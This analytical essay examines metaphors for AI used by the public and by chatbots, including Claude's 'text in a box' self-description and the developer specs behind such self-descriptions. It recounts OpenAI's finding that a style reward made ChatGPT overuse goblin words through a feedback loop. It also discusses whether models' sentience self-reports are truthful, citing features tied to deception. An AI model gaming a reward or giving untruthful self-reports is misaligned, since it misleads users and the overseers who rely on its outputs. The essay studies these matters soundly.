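On a generous reading, 15 of the 20 metaphors from the public have a counterpart in the chatbots' answers. For example, the public's "synthesizer", which combines materials into something new, resembles the algorithmic chef. The five without a counterpart are the computer, the child, the god, the thief and characters from folklore such as the fairy godmother. The overlap fits the idea that ChatGPT and Claude mostly gave Nerlich common human metaphors in fancier wording. The omissions prove little, since even 43 answers drawn at random from the public's would contain no thief about four times in five.

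Neither the chatbots' metaphors nor the public's were mostly magical. Nerlich writes that most of the chatbots' metaphors had "a rather magical aura", but only 4 of the 43 entries in her list, or about 9%, are openly supernatural (the crystal ball, the oracle, the djinn and the wizard). In Cheng and colleagues' study, genies, gods and folklore characters together make up about 6% of the public's answers. The two percentages measure different things, because Nerlich's list counts each metaphor once while Cheng and colleagues counted everyone who used it.

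The participants' reasons matter as much as their metaphors, because sorting the answers only by a word such as "friend" would miss differences in what people meant. One participant wrote that AI is like having "a forever friend because they cant get up and leave". A student in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* gave nearly the same reason, that AI is a friend "because it is always there for us", but meant it kindly.

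### How the public's metaphors changed

Cheng and colleagues measured three qualities in each metaphor. The first was anthropomorphism, or how far it treats AI as human. A language model estimated how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI", compared with "it":

A = log( [P(he) + P(she)] / P(it) )

"He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as anthropomorphic. To score warmth and competence, the researchers took lists of words that psychologists associate with each quality and its opposite, and converted them into numerical representations of meaning. They then measured how close each metaphor was to the warm or competent end of each scale.

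These scores can be badly wrong for a single answer. The method rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Monthly averages of about a thousand answers are more reliable, as long as the method makes similar mistakes every month.

Over the period, anthropomorphism rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. More people called AI a teacher, a friend, an assistant or a god, and fewer called it a computer, a search engine or a mirror. Fortune (2025) mentions the fall in competence alongside widespread publicity about AI's errors, which is a plausible explanation, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

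The metaphors also helped predict people's trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. This partly supports Nerlich's view that metaphors matter, but each person took part only once, so the data can't show whether thinking of AI as a thief reduces trust or people who already distrust AI choose that word.

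### Did metaphors move from magical to material?

In a November 2025 post on Making Science Public, Nerlich compared her 2024 list of metaphors with a new one and described seven shifts, including one "from magical to material". She argues that early metaphors, such as the crystal ball, the oracle, the wizard and the djinn, invited "passive wonder", while later ones, such as the blurry JPEG, fast food, auto-complete and plastic, invite investigation. People can examine a JPEG or study what plastic is made of.

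Nerlich's 2024 list came mostly from chatbots. For 2025, she searched Google Scholar and Scopus for academic papers on AI metaphors, mostly from that year, used Claude to help condense what she found, and added some metaphors she had come across while writing. Because critical scholars write critical papers, she might have found a shift from material to magical metaphors if she had surveyed scholars in 2024 and chatbots in 2025.

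Nerlich says that the sources of the metaphors changed, from technology companies, early adopters and AI systems to critical scholars, teachers and students. Some of this change may be part of the history, as she treats it, but anyone who asked chatbots one year and read journals the next would find the same shift. The choice of people can matter even within one period. Cheng and colleagues found that women and non-binary people used genie metaphors more often than men, and non-white participants used them more often than white participants.

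Nerlich's earlier collection is a better comparison, because it also drew on what people had written. In April 2024, four months before the chatbots' list, she gathered human metaphors for AI on Making Science Public. They already included the blurry JPEG, snake oil, bullshit and several kinds of pollution, along with genies and a sorcerer's apprentice. In June 2024 she came across an article with "Colonizing Loudspeaker" in its title, a metaphor she later counted among those of 2025. People were therefore using magical and material metaphors at the same time.

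Nerlich's November post also contains evidence against a clean break between early and later metaphors. She lists the blurry JPEG and "autocompletion on steroids" among the early ones, then uses the JPEG and auto-complete as examples of the later ones. She acknowledges that the boundaries between her lists are "very fuzzy and overlapping" and that critical metaphors form a continuum from the early 2020s.

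Magical metaphors also persisted in 2025. Nerlich's survey of that year's research includes sorcerers, golems, genies and a "magic key", as Vietnamese teachers called generative AI. She writes that oracles and time travellers had largely vanished from academic discussion, but chatbots still used both in the metaphors that Conoscenti collected and published that year.

One problem is that "magical" and "flattering" are different qualities. A Swiss army knife is flattering but material. A Ouija board is supernatural, but Nerlich lists it among the "critical and grounded" metaphors of 2025, and she had already found it on social media in August 2024. Her evidence fits a shift from praise to criticism better than a shift from magical to material metaphors, though the change of sources weakens the case for both.

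Some evidence for a shift doesn't depend on her two lists. In November 2025 the Australian Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop" as its word of the year, and *The Economist* and Merriam-Webster chose "slop". The word is material and rude, and the three choices suggest that it had spread well beyond academic critics. Nerlich's claim that critical metaphors had become more specific is also plausible, since "fast food" identifies a fault more clearly than "double-edged sword", but her survey doesn't count how often people used either.

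Cheng and colleagues asked the same question in the same way each month, so their data are better suited to detecting change. God metaphors became more common and computer metaphors less common, with no significant trend for genie metaphors, which doesn't suggest a shift from magical to material metaphors. But the data end in August 2024, the month of Nerlich's list, so they can't show how the public's metaphors changed afterwards.

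The simplest way to test the chatbots is to ask them the same question again. Nerlich did roughly that in November 2025, and Claude described itself as "text in a box".

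## Explaining why the self-descriptions changed

In November 2025, Nerlich was talking to Claude about AI and metaphors when she sent a message by mistake. Claude replied that this happens to everyone and that it couldn't judge, because "I'm just text in a box!" When Nerlich said she would add the phrase to her list, Claude said it was apt ("Contained, bounded, flat"), though it left out interactivity. Claude also considered it much better than "digital assistant" or "knowledge engine", and "more honest somehow". In a footnote to her 14 November post on Making Science Public, Nerlich described the change since her first experiments as "from hype to humility".

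She later wrote, on Making Science Public in February 2026, that the phrase came "when I asked Claude to describe itself", but the footnote shows that she had not asked. This matters because a joke meant to console someone for a slip is almost bound to be self-deprecating, while the direct request she made to ChatGPT in October 2023 invites something more impressive. She was also comparing two different chatbots, and ChatGPT had already made modest remarks about itself in March 2023. Some of the change she set out to explain may therefore come from her choice of exchanges to compare.

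Claude's calling the phrase "more honest" is also weak evidence. Nerlich had just welcomed the phrase, and she regarded "knowledge engine" as a metaphor from the early period of wonder. If that view had come up earlier in the conversation, Claude may just have been agreeing with her.

"Text in a box" describes the chat window fairly but not the model, which is a very large set of numerical weights that a computer uses to calculate each next word. The phrase also leaves out that, by November 2025, Claude could search the web and run code. A modest metaphor can mislead people as well as a grand one, since someone who thinks of Claude as text in a box may not be careful enough about what they allow it to do.

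### From advertising to design

In October 2023, Nerlich asked on Making Science Public what training data could have made ChatGPT so hyperbolic. She first suggested that its metaphors were "probably based on anthropomorphised language used in its promotion". Advertising for ChatGPT itself can't explain much, because the models behind it at the time had learned mostly from text written before OpenAI released it in November 2022. However, companies had been promoting other AI products for years.

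By February 2026 Nerlich was giving more weight to the language of magic. Developers talk of "spellcasting", "alchemy" and "invoking", and companies decorate AI products with wands and sparkles. She thinks that chatbots reproduce this language when they describe themselves. She connects it with "enchanted determinism", a term that Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford introduced in 2020. The sociologist Max Weber had associated calculation and prediction with disenchantment, the loss of magic from people's view of the world. Campolo and Crawford pointed out that experts describe deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, in magical terms because they find its workings hard to interpret, even though it consists of calculation and prediction. "Determinism" refers to the belief that the system's results are reliable. An oracle fits both parts of the term, because people are supposed to trust it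 without knowing how it works.

Developers' talk of magic helps explain why a model would call itself an oracle or a djinn, but not why it would stop. Newer models can still be trained on the older examples, and Nerlich writes that such talk is still common. Newer models have presumably also learned from more criticism of AI, which could make them less likely to use these metaphors, but she doesn't make that argument.

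To explain the change, Nerlich turns to a design paper, *(Un)making AI Magic*. In it, Lupetti and Murray-Rust (2024) analysed 52 projects by master's students and identified seven design principles, which differ in how magical they make AI seem. Nerlich places the principles on a scale from enchantment to disenchantment and applies one of them, "manifest mechanisms", to Claude. This principle means making a system's workings visible, for instance by showing how data moves through it. She suggests that Claude's description of itself as "text in a box" could come from a deliberate choice to apply something like this principle, but that it could also come from refined safety guidelines or simply a different prompting context.

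Nerlich finds it "striking" that the change fits the scale, but any move from a grand description to a plain one would fit a scale that runs from magical to plain, whatever caused it. The phrase also doesn't reveal a mechanism, so "I predict the next word from patterns in text" would have been a better example of the principle.

### How to tell the causes apart

The first step is to ask successive versions of the same chatbot the same question many times, to see whether the answers changed. If they became plainer, further comparisons could help separate the causes.

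| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | An older and a newer model, both before post-training | The newer model already describes itself more plainly |
| Post-training | One model before and after post-training | The plain descriptions appear only afterwards |
| System prompt | One model with and without its standing instructions | The descriptions become grander without the instructions |
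| Conversation | A direct question in a new chat, and an apology for a message sent by mistake | Only the apology brings out modest jokes |

Some of these tests are hard for an outsider to run. Companies rarely release their commercial models as they were before post-training, so a researcher would probably have to use an open model such as OLMo, and the result might not apply to Claude. A model that hasn't been post-trained also continues text instead of answering questions, so the researcher would have to give it the start of a sentence, such as "As an AI, I am like", and then give the post-trained model the same words.

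OpenAI also removes old models from ChatGPT. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it removed GPT-4o in February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models in March. Conversations begun with GPT-5.1 continued automatically on newer models, so someone who returned to an old chat would be talking to a different model.

System prompts are easier to study. *Background to Claude's uncertainty* quotes several versions of Claude's system prompt, though the LessWrong post's author calls it "low-effort" and invites corrections. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 onwards, Anthropic used the prompt to tell Claude to treat its own consciousness as an open question. In August 2025 Anthropic added that Claude should avoid first-person talk of feelings and "focus more on what can be objectively observed about its functioning". A chatbot following that instruction might well describe itself as text in a box.

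However, Anthropic dropped these passages with the Claude 4.5 models, the first of which it released at the end of September 2025. If Nerlich was using a 4.5 model in November, its system prompt no longer contained the August instruction. The instruction could still have had an indirect effect because, as the LessWrong post points out, Claude's training data probably includes many answers from earlier Claude models that received such instructions. That effect would remain even without the current system prompt.

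### What developers want models to say about themselves

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool", one of the most common metaphors for AI. OpenAI wants the assistant to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". A model that followed this rule could still call itself a Swiss army knife, but calling itself a "boundless library of knowledge" would be hard to defend. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to the *Model Spec* titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

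According to *James Diacoumis's Shortform*, OpenAI previously had its models deny being conscious but now encourages them to express uncertainty about whether they are.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target for training and evaluation. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these rules. A modest answer from ChatGPT may therefore match the rules without resulting from them.

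Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, which it replaced with a much longer version in January 2026. Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* that the document "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". The Decoder reports that Anthropic regards sophisticated models as "a genuinely novel kind of entity" and wants Claude to see itself neither as a science-fiction robot nor as a digital human. This comes close to a rule about metaphor, since it discourages two of the most familiar source domains for AI.

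"Text in a box" avoids both, but the word "just" fits the constitution badly. Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, and a chatbot that calls itself "just text" has in effect answered that question. The joke came two months before Anthropic published the new constitution, so the constitution can't have caused the joke unless Anthropic was already training Claude on a draft. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith credit several Claude models with contributing to the text, so Claude may have helped write the rules for how it describes itself.

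### Goblins, gardens and soil

On 20 March 2026 Nerlich wrote on Making Science Public about metaphors that nobody had asked for, such as ChatGPT's goblins and the garden in which the agent became the soil. Ted Underwood had started the Bluesky thread three days earlier by complaining that ChatGPT wrote of a "truth-goblin" where a normal person would mention a catch. Another user said that when an agent took a liking to rocks, it then described computer code in terms of layers and sediment.

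A user called Umbra concluded from the goblins that people can "read a system's substrate by watching what metaphors it gravitates toward". On this view, the training text had made "goblin" a natural word for exceptions and odd cases. Nerlich asked Claude, which largely agreed about the goblins and called them "a lexical tic shaped by corpus statistics". It attributed the garden instead to the text building up within the session.

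Six weeks later, OpenAI published its own explanation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces most of the habit to post-training. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for "playful use of language". To teach the model this personality, OpenAI used an automatic score that rewarded answers in that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the score tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problems without those words.

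The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins therefore came up about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI argues that a habit picked up from the internet in general would have spread more evenly.

The goblin mentions also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without the Nerdy prompt as in answers produced with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop, in which the reward made creature words more common, some of the resulting answers became examples for further training, and the model learned the habit more thoroughly from them. OpenAI also found that the model mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, but it judged most mentions of frogs to be legitimate.

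OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Mother Jones reported in *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) that the company resorted to instructing Codex, its coding tool, not to mention "goblins, gremlins, and other creatures".

This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and outsiders can't check the figures. It is still much better evidence than anything on Bluesky, because it compares answers with and without the suspected cause. It also suggests that Claude and a confident Umbra were wrong about the main cause, which supports Nerlich's warning about judging from outside. ChatGPT may have picked up "gremlin" as a playful word for a bug from programmers' writing, but it started using such words so much because of the reward.

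The goblins also suggest that "text in a box" could have a cause Nerlich left out. She considers whether Anthropic chose to make Claude less magical, but the phrase may have been unplanned, as the goblins were at OpenAI. If a reward for playfulness can lead a model to mention trolls in answers about software, a reward for friendliness or honesty could lead it to make self-deprecating jokes.

OpenAI's findings don't explain the garden, which came from an agent running on another company's model. Claude's account remains plausible there, though nobody in the thread tested it.

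### Can a model step outside its metaphor?

Claude told Nerlich that people can notice an inherited metaphor and resist it, for instance when a philosopher asks them to imagine arguing as building something together instead of as war. It called this ability "frame fatigue", which suggests growing tired of a metaphor, or "schema critique", which suggests examining the metaphor one is thinking with. Claude suggested that models in long sessions lack this ability. It added that people have "skin in the game", since they learn from experience when a metaphor misleads them. An agent that writes code gets some of this feedback, because programs fail, but calling a directory a garden doesn't affect whether the programs in it run.

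Nerlich connected these terms with "metaphor resistance", which linguists already study. She has written about it herself, discussing people who use sarcasm and cartoons to attack the idea of a "trickle-down economy". She asked whether an LLM could ever "genuinely resist a metaphor it has adopted", rather than having someone interrupt it, and concluded that the answer "should be no".

In the comments she recorded someone's objection, which she called interesting. It was that Claude had examined metaphors critically in that same conversation, so models can evidently "stand back and reflect if made to", even if they don't do so while using a metaphor.

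Her footnote of November 2025 contains an even better example. Claude called itself text in a box and, one message later, pointed out that the metaphor missed its interactivity. Nerlich hadn't asked what was wrong with the phrase and had said only that she would add it to her list.

Nerlich could reply that her message was still an interruption from outside. But if needing outside prompting disqualifies a model, it should disqualify many people too. Most English speakers never question the idea of argument as war until somebody points it out, and in Claude's own example it takes a philosopher to do so.

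There is also little evidence that agents generally fail to drop or question a metaphor on their own. People post about strange cases, such as an agent that describes itself as soil, and rarely about an agent that mentions a garden once and continues its task. A fair test would introduce a metaphor early in many long sessions and count how often the agent drops or questions it without any further message from a person.

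### Chatbots as experts on chatbots

Much of the analysis in the March post came from Claude. Nerlich says so and marks where the conversation begins and ends. Claude's hypotheses, though, sound like findings. It told her, for example, that models seem to get worse at restraining their metaphors over long sessions, and suggested that this might be the most significant empirical observation in the thread. But the thread consisted of a few anecdotes, and nobody had compared long sessions with short ones.

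OpenAI also used AI to investigate the goblins, with Codex helping to compare the answers from training. Codex had the relevant data, whereas Claude had only the Bluesky posts and whatever it had learned about language models in training. OpenAI then tested the suspected cause by tracking how often the words appeared with and without the Nerdy prompt.

It is harder to tell whether a model is any better informed about itself, and most of the available evidence concerns consciousness. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Berg and colleagues (2025) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models prompts that directed them to their own processing. The models frequently reported subjective experience after these prompts but almost always denied it after control prompts. *Claude and performative uncertainty* gives figures for two older Claude models, which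 reported experience in 0–2% of control answers and 100% of answers after a self-referential prompt, although the models themselves had not changed.

Berg and colleagues also found that a Llama model became more likely to claim consciousness when they suppressed internal features they associated with deception or role-play. Those features may affect other things as well, so the result does not necessarily mean that the usual denials are an act. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* more directly examines models' internal activity for signs of whether they are being truthful about their own sentience, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

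"Text in a box" is a much smaller claim than "I am conscious", but it has the same weakness. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* distinguishes two ways Claude could have come to express uncertainty about its nature. Training may have rewarded uncertain answers and penalised confident ones, or Claude may have considered Anthropic's reasons, in a setting where it could disagree without penalty, and accepted them. Either process could have produced the same modest joke. Claude's remark that the phrase was "more honest" doesn't help to decide between them, because training could have rewarded that remark too.
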